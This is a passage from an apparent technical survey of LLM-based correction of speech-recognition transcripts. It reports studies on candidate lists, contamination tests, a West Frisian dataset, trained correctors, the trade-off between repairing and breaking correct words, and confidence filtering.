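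These prompts used task-activating prompting, which Yang and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. Before presenting the transcripts, the user asks the model broad questions about the field, then narrows them down to the task. The user can also add worked examples. According to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026), prompts of this kind let general language models match models tuned to the subject at rescoring, and adding fine-tuning lowered their error rate below the N-best oracle's.

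GPT-3.5 corrected one sentence from the business news with a word that was missing from its input. In the two best candidates, bankers in Hong Kong were lending to "xinnepec" and "xinepec". GPT-3.5 wrote "Sinopec", a Chinese oil company whose name was not in the recogniser's training data. The sentence also mentioned China's petrochemical industry, so the model could combine the sound of the misspelling with what it had learned about the industry.

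#### One candidate or several?

Ma and colleagues measured how much the list of candidate transcripts contributes. They tested on audiobooks, TED talks and the Artie Bias Corpus, a set of sentences read by volunteers. Of these, their recogniser had been trained only on audiobooks, using 960 hours from LibriSpeech. They gave GPT-3.5 between one and ten candidate transcripts and no examples.

| Input to GPT-3.5 | Audiobooks | TED talks | Volunteers' readings |
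|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.90% | 13.53% | 23.67% |
| 1 candidate | 8.25% | 11.95% | 21.19% |
| 3 candidates | 7.01% | 11.31% | 18.84% |
| 5 candidates | 6.64% | 11.35% | 18.73% |
| 10 candidates | 6.69% | 11.29% | 18.72% |

On audiobooks, GPT-3.5 made the transcripts worse when given only one candidate, because it rewrote correct sentences into ones that sounded more reasonable. With five candidates, it made them slightly better. On the other two sets, it improved the transcripts even with one candidate, because there were far more errors to find. Using ten candidates instead of five made almost no difference on any of the three sets.

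Ma and colleagues tested whether a simple vote could explain the benefit of giving GPT-3.5 a list of candidate transcripts. They used an older program that aligns the candidates and takes a weighted vote on each word, and it made more errors than the recogniser's top transcript. GPT-3.5 must therefore have been using knowledge of language as well as counting votes.

Candidates from two recognisers helped more than candidates from one. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024) combined three candidates from the audiobook recogniser with two from a small version of Whisper. On their own, the recognisers had WERs of 6.90% and 7.37% on audiobooks. Voting on the combined list gave 5.95%, and GPT-4 gave 4.72%. With five candidates from the audiobook recogniser alone, GPT-4 reached 5.79%. This fits the limits set by information theory, because the second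 recogniser processed the same audio differently and its output contained information about the speech that the first had discarded.

The list helps less when its candidates are nearly the same. Averaged over the three test sets, GPT-4 removed 25.2% of the audiobook recogniser's errors but only 2.6% of Whisper's, and on TED talks it raised Whisper's WER from 3.89% to 4.60%. Ma and colleagues found that the audiobook recogniser's five candidates almost always had five different wordings, but Whisper's five had only about three, because the rest differed only in punctuation or capital letters. Whisper also tends to leave out repetitions and fillers. One TED speaker said "now that that blew my mind" and began the next remark with "and you know". All five of Whisper's candidates dropped the second "that", and three dropped "you know". GPT-3.5 chose the smoother version without either, which counted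 as three missing words.

### Contamination and the West Frisian study

GPT-4 sometimes restored words that were in none of the candidates. In a passage about surgery, all five candidates described the removal of a stomach "without spinning its contents", and GPT-4 changed "spinning" to "spilling". Ma and colleagues attribute such corrections to GPT-4's broad knowledge of the world. But the sentence came from a public test set, so it might have been in GPT-4's training data.

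LibriSpeech consists of readings from public-domain books, so the correct transcripts are also on the web as text. A language model that has memorized a book can fill in the right word without inferring anything from the faulty transcript. This problem is called benchmark contamination. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to test for contamination indirectly.

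Ma and colleagues used a quiz to test whether models had seen the test sets in training. They took 100 sentences from each set, had GPT-4 paraphrase them, and asked a model which of the two versions came from the test set, with "neither" as a third option. A model that had never seen the set should almost never pick the original. GPT-4 picked it for 33% of the LibriSpeech sentences and 22% of those from TED talks, compared with 2% and 9% for two sets that were not freely available. GPT-3.5 picked it for 7% of the LibriSpeech sentences and 5% of the TED sentences. Ma and colleagues regard the contamination of GPT-4 as slight, but the quiz doesn't measure how much of GPT-4's gain came from memorization. Hao and colleagues also note that commercial models have safeguards against reciting training text, which may hide what they have memorized.

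A more direct way to rule out memorization is to record sentences that have never been online. Hao and colleagues did this for West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. They took 103 sentences from a storybook that they could not find in electronic form, and a native speaker wrote another 100 for the study. Four men read the sentences in a sound-insulated room, producing 811 recordings. For comparison, the study used the Frisian part of Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings whose sentences come largely from Wikipedia. Contamination is a particular risk for small languages because the little text that exists online tends to end up in both the training data and the tests.

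The recogniser was XLS-R, a model trained on about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5.5 hours of Frisian from Common Voice, then gave its five best candidate transcripts to several language models. In the prompt, they described the language model as an expert in Frisian and asked for corrections that sounded close to the candidates. The strongest model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

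| Method | WER on Common Voice | WER on unpublished text |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Recogniser with a three-word language model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| N-best oracle | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1, writing freely | 8.9% | 13.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.1 are its best results from prompts with zero to ten examples. Its error rate on Common Voice was 12.1% when it could only select one of the five candidates, no better than that of the simple model that counts three-word sequences. When it could write its own transcript, its error rate on both sets was lower than if it had always selected the best candidate.

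In one example, the reference is "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn" ("there were only about twenty people at the information evening"). The recogniser's top candidate began "de wine mat" and split the last word into "ynformaasje jûn". The other four candidates had the same split and began "de wine moat", "de wiene mat", "de wiene moat" and "de wine hat". Two of them had "wiene" ("were") right, but none of the five had "der" ("there"), "mar" ("only") or the unsplit "ynformaasjejûn", so even the best candidate had four errors against a nine-word reference. GPT-5.1 wrote the whole sentence correctly, but when it had to select one of the candidates, it chose the top one, which had five errors.

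GPT-5.1 cut the WER by about a third on both Common Voice and the unpublished text. If it had relied on remembered test sentences, it should have gained much less on the unpublished text. On Common Voice, it repaired 1,751 of 3,866 errors and added 422 new ones. On the unpublished text, it repaired 1,129 of 2,627 and added 222. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two sets also differ in their speakers, recording conditions and difficulty, and the unpublished set has only 203 sentences. But memory of the test sentences cannot explain a fall in WER from 21.1% to 13.8% on text that was never online. GPT-5.1 had presumably learned Frisian from other texts, which is the kind of prior knowledge a corrector is supposed to use.

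A model seems to need knowledge of the language to correct transcripts. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, made the Common Voice transcripts slightly worse. After training on the candidates for 3,921 Frisian recordings, it reached an error rate of 13.4%, an improvement of 0.1 points, and left 97.3% of the sentences unchanged. On the unpublished text, the error rates of both versions were within about 0.3 points of the recogniser's. Fine-tuning had taught Qwen3 to copy the top candidate, which makes sense for a model that knows too little Frisian to improve on it.

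### Correctors trained on a recogniser's own errors

A general language model can estimate well which sentences are likely, but it has little information about the mistakes a particular recogniser makes. In noisy-channel terms, it has a good prior but a poor channel model. In *Revisiting ASR Error Correction with Specialized Models*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2024) trained small correctors at Apple to learn those mistakes. They first published the paper as *Denoising LM* and retitled it in a March 2026 revision.

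To learn a recogniser's errors, a model needs far more pairs of faulty and correct transcripts than anyone has transcribed by hand. Gu and colleagues took 40 million sentences from books, had speech synthesizers read them aloud in many voices, ran the recogniser on the synthetic speech, and paired each output with the original sentence. About 10% of the training data came from real recordings. The main corrector has about 0.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the general models above, and reads one transcript instead of a list.

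Clearer synthetic speech was worse for training. Of the three synthesizers, the one whose speech was easiest to transcribe produced the weakest corrector. On easy validation recordings, the corrected transcripts had a word error rate of 4.1%, compared with 2.1% for the recogniser alone. The recogniser made few errors on such clean speech, so most of the training pairs taught the corrector only to copy its input. This synthesizer also had just one voice, which further reduced the variety of errors.

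On LibriSpeech's two test sets, one of clear recordings and one of harder ones, the recogniser had WERs of 2.2% and 5.3%. The corrector lowered these to 2.0% and 4.1% using only the text. General models given the same single transcripts made them far worse. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, given five examples, had WERs of 7.1% and 13.4%, and the version with 70 billion parameters did no better overall.

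One error suggests why. The recogniser spells words letter by letter and had written "baised" for "raised". The general model changed this to "biased", the common word that looks most like it, while the trained corrector restored "raised". The training data seems to have mattered more than the corrector's architecture, to which Gu and colleagues partly attribute their success. Mistral, a general model with 7 billion parameters, had a WER of 25.8% on the harder set when given five examples. After full fine-tuning on the Apple data, another version of Mistral reached 4.8%, close to the specialised corrector's 4.1%.

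The main result of the Apple work is a word error rate (WER) of 1.5% on the clear recordings and 3.3% on the harder ones, which matches recognisers that had learned from 60,000 hours of additional audio. The corrector proposed several versions of each sentence and the recogniser scored them against the audio, so this is not text-only correction. Training on synthetic speech as well as real recordings had also made the recogniser stronger.

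In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025) at RWTH Aachen University independently rebuilt the method and released all their code. The table compares the two groups' results on the clear and the harder recordings. The baseline is a conventional language model, which learns only from correct text and helps the recogniser choose among possible transcripts.

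| Recogniser | No correction | Conventional language model | Trained corrector, text only | Trained corrector with the recogniser's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.2% / 5.3% | 2.0% / 4.1% | 2.0% / 4.1% | 1.6% / 3.6% |
| Aachen | 2.42% / 5.33% | 2.00% / 4.27% | 2.41% / 5.19% | 1.83% / 4.15% |
| Aachen, also trained on synthetic speech | 2.03% / 4.44% | 1.73% / 3.70% | 2.32% / 4.57% | 1.72% / 3.53% |

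The Aachen group confirmed that a trained corrector can beat a conventional language model when it is combined with the recogniser's scores, but the margin was small, and with half as much training there was no difference. A larger corrector gave the best result, a WER of 1.70% on the clear recordings and 3.44% on the harder ones. The text-only gain largely failed to replicate. It was slight with the weaker recogniser, and with the stronger one the corrector raised the WER on both sets. A few invented passages caused much of the harm. In one case, four sentences alone added 0.35 points to the WER on the harder recordings.

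Koch and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from spelling. Apple's systems wrote one letter at a time, so a misheard word often kept most of its correct letters. The Aachen systems used a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and word pieces, and a wrong piece may not resemble the right one. Another possible cause is that Apple used a synthesizer trained on outside recordings. The Aachen corrector worked much better when it received more than one guess. The version in the last column of the table uses up to twenty, and it made more correct repairs than a version that used only the top guess.

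### Which recognisers and speakers leave the most to correct?

The same corrector can help one recogniser much more than another. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 correct the output of four versions of Whisper on the harder LibriSpeech recordings. The WER fell from 9.50% to 7.91% for the smallest version, but only from 4.93% to 4.86% for the largest. A large recogniser learns a good deal about language in training, so it already avoids many of the errors that a language model could correct.

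Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern across kinds of speech. They trained a new corrector on the output of Parakeet, a strong recogniser from NVIDIA, and applied it without adjustment to eight test sets. On CHiME-6, a set of noisy conversations, the WER fell from 34.0% to 25.8%. On two sets of telephone calls, it fell from 15.5% to 13.5% and from 11.1% to 10.3%. On audiobooks and TED talks, where Parakeet's WER was already 4.0% or lower, it did not change. Differences in transcription style affect WER most in conversations, so some of the gain there may come from changes in style rather than recovered words.

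Gains can be small even when the initial error rate is high. On Chen and colleagues' eighth test set, which contains interviews with speakers of African American English, the fine-tuned LLaMA lowered Whisper's WER only from 21.4% to 19.2%. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on English with African, Australian, Indian and Singaporean accents, for which the initial WER was between 25% and 29%. Without examples, the model removed less than 4% of the errors for the first three accents and added a few for the Singaporean one. With ten examples from the same kind of speech, it removed between 10% and 15%. The compositional oracle for these accents was about 22%, which means that the list did not contain the right word for most of the misheard ones.

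A language model could correct many more errors in West Frisian. The recogniser had been trained on only 5.5 hours of Frisian speech, but its errors were still close enough to the right words for a language model trained on Frisian to identify those words. Correction therefore seems to work best when the recogniser has had little training on the kind of speech it transcribes and the language model has had plenty of training on the language. The second condition may be hard to meet for many small languages, because languages with little recorded speech tend to have little text as well.

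The newest language model in these experiments, GPT-5.1, is older than the strongest models of December 2026, and newer models may well correct more errors. On TED talks, the recogniser alone had a WER of 13.53%. Ma and colleagues reduced this to 11.35% with GPT-3.5 and 9.09% with GPT-4, giving both models the same five candidates. But recognisers are improving too, which leaves fewer errors for a language model to correct and more correct words that it could damage.

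## When does correction make a transcript worse?

Correction makes a transcript worse when the language model introduces more errors than it fixes. An accurate transcript has many correct words and few errors, so a model that improves the output of a weak recogniser can harm the output of a strong one, even if it fixes and introduces errors at the same rates. The change in word error rate (WER) shows only the net effect, so two correctors with the same change in WER can differ greatly in how many correct words they make wrong.

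### The break-even condition

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a short formula that separates repair from damage. It covers any step in which a language model receives an answer and may change it, as long as somebody scores each answer as right or wrong before and after. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before the step and p₁ the share that are right afterwards. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

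p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of the total, and a fraction c of them become right. Right answers make up p₀, and a fraction γ of them become wrong. No other answer changes its status, so the formula is exact. The step does more good than harm if the first term is larger than the second, and dividing both by 1 − p₀ gives the break-even condition:

c > γ p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The table shows what this requires of a corrector that breaks 2% of the right answers it receives.

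| Right before correction | Multiplier p₀ / (1 − p₀) | Correction rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 98% | 49 | 98% |

If 95% of answers are already right, a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 of the right answers (about 5.3%) does net harm even if it repairs every wrong answer.

The West Frisian experiment by Hao and colleagues gives realistic rates of repair and new error if we treat each word as an answer. On Common Voice, GPT-5.1 repaired 45% of the errors and added new ones equal to about 1.7% of the words that had been right. At those rates, correction breaks even at a WER of about 3.6%. The Frisian transcripts, at 13.5%, were far above that point. Correction would raise a WER of 2.2%, like that of Apple's recogniser on clear audiobook recordings, to about 2.9%. This calculation ignores inserted words, and it probably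 overstates the benefit of correction, since the few errors that a strong recogniser makes tend to be hard to spot.

*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) treats correction at low error rates as a choice between editing the transcript and leaving it alone. It measures over-correction as the share of edits that make a correct word wrong, which was roughly one in five for GPT-5.1 on the Frisian recordings.

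A net change in score doesn't show how often a model corrects errors or how often it introduces them. In an experiment that Reitich reanalyzed, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or it may have corrected all nine and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

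The rates also depend on the task and on what else the model receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in the prompt. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong the second time, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Extra material can also make a model break more correct work. When Llama revised 357 computer programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 without suggestions from Mistral and 100 with them.

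Few studies of transcript correction report results for correct and faulty inputs separately. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does so for 2,647 recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech movements imprecise. The recogniser had transcribed 1,080 of the recordings perfectly. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B lowered the WER of the faulty transcripts from 21.98% to 21.74% but raised that of the perfect ones from zero to 0.46%. A reader who saw only the overall WER, which went from 13.63% to 13.66%, might conclude that the model had done almost nothing.

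### Repairs and damage, word by word

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted the words a corrector repaired and the words it damaged, with and without access to the recording. Their main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both text and audio. They gave it either its own draft, written from the recording in a single pass, or a transcript from a separate recogniser (GigaAM for Russian, Whisper for English).

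Gemini corrected its own drafts and the speech recognisers' transcripts, once from the text alone and once with the audio. In a fifth condition, a control, it received the audio and a new prompt but no transcript. The recordings were 2,260 synthesized readings of Russian sentences on scientific subjects, 270 passages from Russian audiobooks and 284 English medical dictations. Gemini's drafts had word error rates of 2.4% on the scientific sentences, 10.0% on the audiobooks and 17.7% on the dictations, compared with 4.0%, 7.3% and 16.1% for the recognisers' transcripts.

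The table gives the change in WER in percentage points, so a minus sign means an improvement. The figure in brackets is the break-rate, the share of error-free transcripts that had at least one error after correction.

| Input to Gemini | Synthetic Russian | Russian audiobooks | English medical dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draft, text only | +2.78 (31.9%) | −0.38 (16.3%) | −0.88 (12.8%) |
| Own draft with audio | −0.14 (2.6%) | −0.83 (1.0%) | −0.79 (2.3%) |
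| Recogniser's transcript, text only | −0.69 (18.1%) | −0.48 (4.0%) | +0.05 (13.8%) |
| Recogniser's transcript with audio | −2.17 (2.6%) | −1.65 (3.0%) | −1.52 (6.9%) |
| Audio only, compared with the draft | −0.01 | −0.18 | −2.53 |

Gemini introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of its own correct drafts when it worked without the audio, compared with between 1% and 3% when it had the audio. In one medical dictation, the draft correctly read "loss of hair". Gemini changed this to "loss of hearing", which is also a common complaint, when it had only the text, but left the phrase unchanged when it had the audio.

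Reitich's formula gives the effect of the first of these rates on the synthetic recordings, where 79% of the drafts were already perfect. Breaking 31.9% of those spoils about 25% of all the drafts, more than the 21% that were faulty to begin with. Even if Gemini had repaired every faulty draft, the share of perfect ones would have fallen from 79% to about 75%. At the 2.6% break rate with audio, it would have needed to repair only a tenth of the faulty drafts completely to keep the share at 79%.

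The synthetic set is an extreme case because its drafts had so few errors to correct. On the two sets of natural speech, text-only correction lowered the WER slightly, though the improvement could be due to chance. Correction can look harmless on average even though it introduced errors into one in six or eight of the drafts that had been correct.

#### An exact account of the change

Kudryavtsev and colleagues split each change in WER into three parts:

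fall in WER = (R − D + I₀ − I₁) / N

R is the number of reference words that were wrong or missing before correction and right afterwards, and D is the number that were right before and wrong or missing afterwards. I₀ and I₁ are the numbers of inserted words before and after correction, and N is the number of words in the reference. In the kitchen example, suppose a model turns "turn the feet down in kitchen" into "turn down the heat in the kitchen". It repairs "heat" and "the", but removes "down" from its proper place and inserts it earlier, so R − D + I₀ − I₁ is 2 − 1 + 0 − 1, or zero.

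Like Reitich's formula, this one is always exact, but it doesn't count edits that replace one wrong word with another. For example, Whisper transcribed "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", and Gemini, working without the audio, changed that to "oxycontin", an opioid. The formula treats this edit as neither repair nor damage, although the new error is more dangerous because it names a real drug.

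Audio reduced damage to both kinds of transcript, but it increased repair of the recognisers' transcripts and reduced repair of Gemini's own drafts. On medical dictation, repair of the recognisers' transcripts rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of the reference words. In one case, Whisper had written "see you soon" where the speaker said "seizure", and Gemini corrected this only when it had the audio. In one of its own drafts, Gemini recognized "forxa" as the diabetes drug Forxiga from the text alone, but kept the mistake when it had the audio.

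Kudryavtsev and colleagues hypothesise that the recording added new evidence to the recogniser's transcript but not to Gemini's own draft, which Gemini had already written from the recording. Alternatively, Gemini may have ignored its draft and transcribed the recording again, which would produce the same low rates of damage and repair.

On medical dictation, using the audio during correction prevented a good deal of damage but made no measurable difference to WER. Of the 182 words that the drafts had inserted, 77 were halves of compounds that the reference writes as one word, such as "post operative". Text-only correction joined many of these, but correction with audio did not. If the scoring had ignored such spelling differences, correction with audio might have had the lower WER.

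#### Different prompts and a second model

The instructions changed along with the audio, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the audio. The text-only instructions were to correct only likely mistakes in the draft and leave anything doubtful unchanged. With the audio, the instructions were to transcribe the recording again, using the draft as a hint. Gemini did more damage without the audio, even though the stricter text-only instructions should have reduced damage, so the difference in wording strengthens that finding.

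The finding about repair is weakened because the text-only prompt for recognisers' transcripts barred Gemini from adding or deleting words, which ruled out replacing "see you soon" with "seizure". The measured gain in repair is therefore an upper limit on what the audio contributed. Prompt wording can have a large effect. On medical dictation, the control differed from the original draft only in its prompt, and its WER was 2.53 points lower.

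The pattern did not recur with Voxtral, an open model that Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested on 659 of the same recordings. Voxtral rarely edits. Given only the text, it reduced the errors in 1.5% to 3.8% of its faulty drafts, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. Adding the audio increased its repairs in all six comparisons, while damage fell in three and rose in three. Audio may therefore reduce editing by a model that edits too much and increase repairs by one that edits too little, but two models are too few to establish this. A third model, GPT Audio, raised the recogniser's WER by more than eight points on two of the three sets even though it had the recording.

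### Kinds of unwanted edit

Many harmful edits replace an unusual word with a more common one. Jurafsky and Martin's warning about simple noisy-channel correctors applies here too, because a language model without access to the audio has to rely heavily on its prior. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned LLaMA model changed "teased" to "asked" in the correct transcript "cub bear teased his papa". The model's training data contained forms of "ask" 424 times and forms of "tease" seven times.

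Correction can also remove specialist terms from a transcript, for the same reason. On the synthetic Russian recordings, Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that text-only correction reduced the share of scientific terms that appeared in the transcript from 69.0% to 66.1%. The share of wrong characters almost quadrupled while the share of wrong words only doubled, which suggests that Gemini was replacing whole words rather than adjusting their spelling.

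A model may also correct the speaker's grammar. In another of Hernandez and colleagues' examples, the speaker said "what apple trading at" and the model changed "what" to "what's". In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of asking for grammar correction. GPT-3.5 lowered the WER of a small Whisper model from 8.51% to 6.76%, but only to 6.90% when the prompt also told it to correct grammar. With an instruction to keep corrections close in sound to the original, the WER was 6.65%. These differences are small, and "what's" might not count as an error if the reference transcript recorded what the speaker meant rather than the exact words.

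Paraphrase does more harm because it can remove traces of the right words. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the recogniser transcribed "almost stunned" as "all o stunned", and a general language model rewrote it as "all aghast", which is close in meaning but contains neither original word. In the same study, the recogniser transcribed "they are all criminals" as "the are oul criminals", and the language model reversed the meaning by changing it to "there are no criminals". A model may also replace a correct phrase with a more familiar one, as when "john peter judas" became "john the baptist".

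Language models sometimes continue a transcript or reply to it instead of correcting it. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports examples from models that were given a transcript and a plain request to correct it. One transcript ended mid-sentence, at "by saying", and the model continued the story with an invented quotation. Another read "where is the nist hotel", and the model replied that it couldn't answer the question. Other outputs were blank or repeated a single word many times.

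Gu and colleagues counted the words in general models' output that were in neither the recogniser's transcript nor the reference. These invented words accounted for between 3% and 12% of the output, depending on the model and the prompt. For Apple's small trained corrector, the figure was zero.

### Checking before and after an edit

Fang and colleagues tried to prevent such edits, without any training, by dividing correction into three stages. First, the language model judges whether a sentence contains an error, and leaves the sentence unchanged if it finds none. Second, the model locates the suspect word, writes out its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and chooses the one that fits. For example, it changes "bread" to "breed" in "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers". It repeats this process until it reports more confidence in the new sentence than in the old one.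 Third, the model checks whether it completed every step and used the required format. If it didn't, the program restores the original sentence.

The table shows DeepSeek-V2's results on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin recordings. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so researchers usually score transcripts by character error rate, which applies the WER formula to characters. From the third row on, each procedure includes the ones above it.

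| Procedure | Character error rate | Part due to inserted characters |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06% | 0.12% |
| Plain prompt | 53.10% | 38.76% |
| Error detection first | 8.19% | 2.10% |
| Reasoning in steps | 7.05% | 0.68% |
| Repetition until confident | 4.89% | 0.27% |
| Final verification | 4.69% | 0.20% |

Nearly three quarters of the errors under the plain prompt were extra characters. Much of the fall in the error rate from 53.10% to 8.19% therefore came from removing surplus text, which a simple check on output length might also have caught. Detection and step-by-step reasoning still left the transcripts worse than no correction. With all the stages, DeepSeek-V2 corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. The gain was modest for a procedure that processed about four times as much input text as the plain prompt and generated three times as much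 output. GPT-4o did better with the same procedure, reaching an error rate of 4.32%.

Error-free text gives the clearest test of such safeguards, because every edit to it is a mistake. *CLFEC* (2026) applies this test to professional writing in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 1.1 edits per 100 characters when it worked with retrieved reference material, and still made 0.39 when it worked as an agent.

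#### Using the recogniser's confidence

A program can use the recogniser's own probabilities to decide which transcripts to correct. The selected transcripts have a lower p₀, so under the break-even condition a given amount of damage is easier to outweigh. Reitich proposes a similar rule for whole groups of tasks: estimate c and γ on a trial sample, and apply the step only if the formula predicts a gain. Under this rule, the step was skipped at all five difficulty levels of the arithmetic problems on which Mistral's solutions misled Llama, which avoided a fall in accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%.

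Naderi and colleagues were among the first to test confidence filtering with large language models. In one version, GPT-3.5 received a transcript only if Whisper's confidence in at least one word was below 0.7. On clear audiobook recordings, correction lowered the smallest Whisper model's WER from 8.13% to 6.55% and a medium-sized model's from 4.27% to 3.42%. The large model's WER rose from 2.78% to 2.86%, even though the filter withheld almost half of the transcripts. GPT-4 improved the smallest model's transcripts more than GPT-3.5 did, but it raised the large model's WER further, to 3.21%.

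Hernandez and colleagues put the confidence scores into the prompt instead. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 on 130,000 transcripts of speech from people with Parkinson's disease. The model received each word with a score in brackets, such as 1.00 for "how" and 0.61 for "rafelles", and learned to write "how many refills". The table compares the WER of this method, a corrector that received no scores, and a filter that sent a transcript for correction only if some word had low confidence.

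| Speech | No correction | Correction without scores | Word-level filter | Scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shared among speakers | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO, a separate collection | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

On the shared sentences, every method removed more than two thirds of the errors, probably because the training data included many of the same sentences. On the other two sets, correction without scores made the transcripts worse, and on TORGO it almost doubled the WER. Using the scores prevented this, but the results were only slightly better than with no correction. The method is also sensitive to how the program calculates confidence. With Whisper as the recogniser, the WER on TORGO fell from 8.64% to 8.51% with the best setting but rose to 15.40% with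 the worst.

Confidence filtering is limited by its scores, which often fail to identify errors. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tested several detectors on recordings from distant microphones, looking for errors that a cleaner recording would have prevented. They set each detector so that 70% of the word pieces it flagged were wrong. On recorded meetings from AMI, a detector that used only the spread of the recogniser's probabilities found 4% of the errors, while one they had trained on both sound and text found 32.5%. On one of their other three sets, the trained detector found only 10%.

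### Limiting what the model may change

Parashar and colleagues' system flags doubtful passages and asks the speaker to repeat them. A language model then uses the repetition to rewrite those passages, and the program prevents changes to any other words. This lowered the WER by up to 24%, though some of the gain came from the new recording. *RECOVER* (2026) also restricts the language model. Any name it introduces must come from a known list, and the system verifies each edit before accepting it.

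Relevant context can also reduce over-editing, though it doesn't always make correction worthwhile. *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested correction on Chinese conversations that a recogniser had transcribed with a character error rate of 27.94%. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters raised the rate to 36.40% and 35.66%. When the system also retrieved names and terms from earlier in the conversation, the rates were 31.76% and 29.04%, still worse than no correction. A high initial error rate makes it easier for a model to fix at least as many errors as it adds, but the model must still be able to find the right words. The newer Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, lowered the rate slightly even without the retrieved terms, to 27.61% and 27.47%.

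Fine-tuning on the right kind of errors can teach a model to leave correct transcripts alone. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 31,123 transcripts of dysarthric speech. The best of them, Qwen2-7B, lowered the WER of faulty transcripts from 21.98% to 18.79%, and all four kept the WER of correct transcripts below 0.6%. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on *HyPoradise*, which contains mostly standard speech, raised the WER of correct transcripts to 5.05% and that of faulty transcripts to 24.25%. The same type of Llama model did far better when trained on dysarthric speech, so these increases were mainly due to the training data.

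Some of the errors that the *HyPoradise* model introduced were only differences in style. In 37.1% of the perfect transcripts that it made worse, the mismatch involved writing out a contraction, such as "do not" for "don't". On transcripts that already contained errors, the model raised the WER but slightly improved the accuracy of the intents and slots that another program extracted.

*ASR-EC Benchmark* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to correct errors made by commercial Chinese speech recognisers. It found that prompting was ineffective and that fine-tuning helped only some of the language models. Correction using both the transcript and the audio gave the best results.

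## What inside a language model does the correcting?

The language models in these experiments had no built-in rule for changing "feet" to "heat", so any correcting they do must come from the same computation that predicts ordinary text. Researchers have examined several open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to find out which parts matter when the input contains errors. Most of this work uses typos, because an experimenter can add them to clean text and compare the model's internal state with and without them. Other studies test what information models contain about how words sound, which is more relevant to correcting speech transcripts.

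### How a typo changes the input

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes two, "you" and "neg". The extra letter replaces the vector for "young" with two unrelated ones, including the vector for "you", a common word with its own meaning.

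Tokenizers also split many correctly spelled words. "Ostriches", for example, can become four tokens. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when every ordinary word in the input stays whole.

GPT-4's success with scrambled text in 2023 was therefore surprising. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) shuffled all the letters within each word of 418 sentences, taken from recent news so that the models were unlikely to have memorized them. For example, GPT-4 correctly turned "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" into "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". On average, its output needed 95% fewer letter edits to match the original sentence than the scrambled version did. GPT-4 could also answer questions about scrambled passages, keeping 87.8% of the advantage that a readable passage gave it over one with random letters. Other models did much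 worse when the first and last letters of each word were also out of place. Cao and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internals, so they could only suggest explanations, such as its size or the many errors in its training text.

### Rejoining the pieces of a word

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every token's position in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons, transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at the last position determines the next token.

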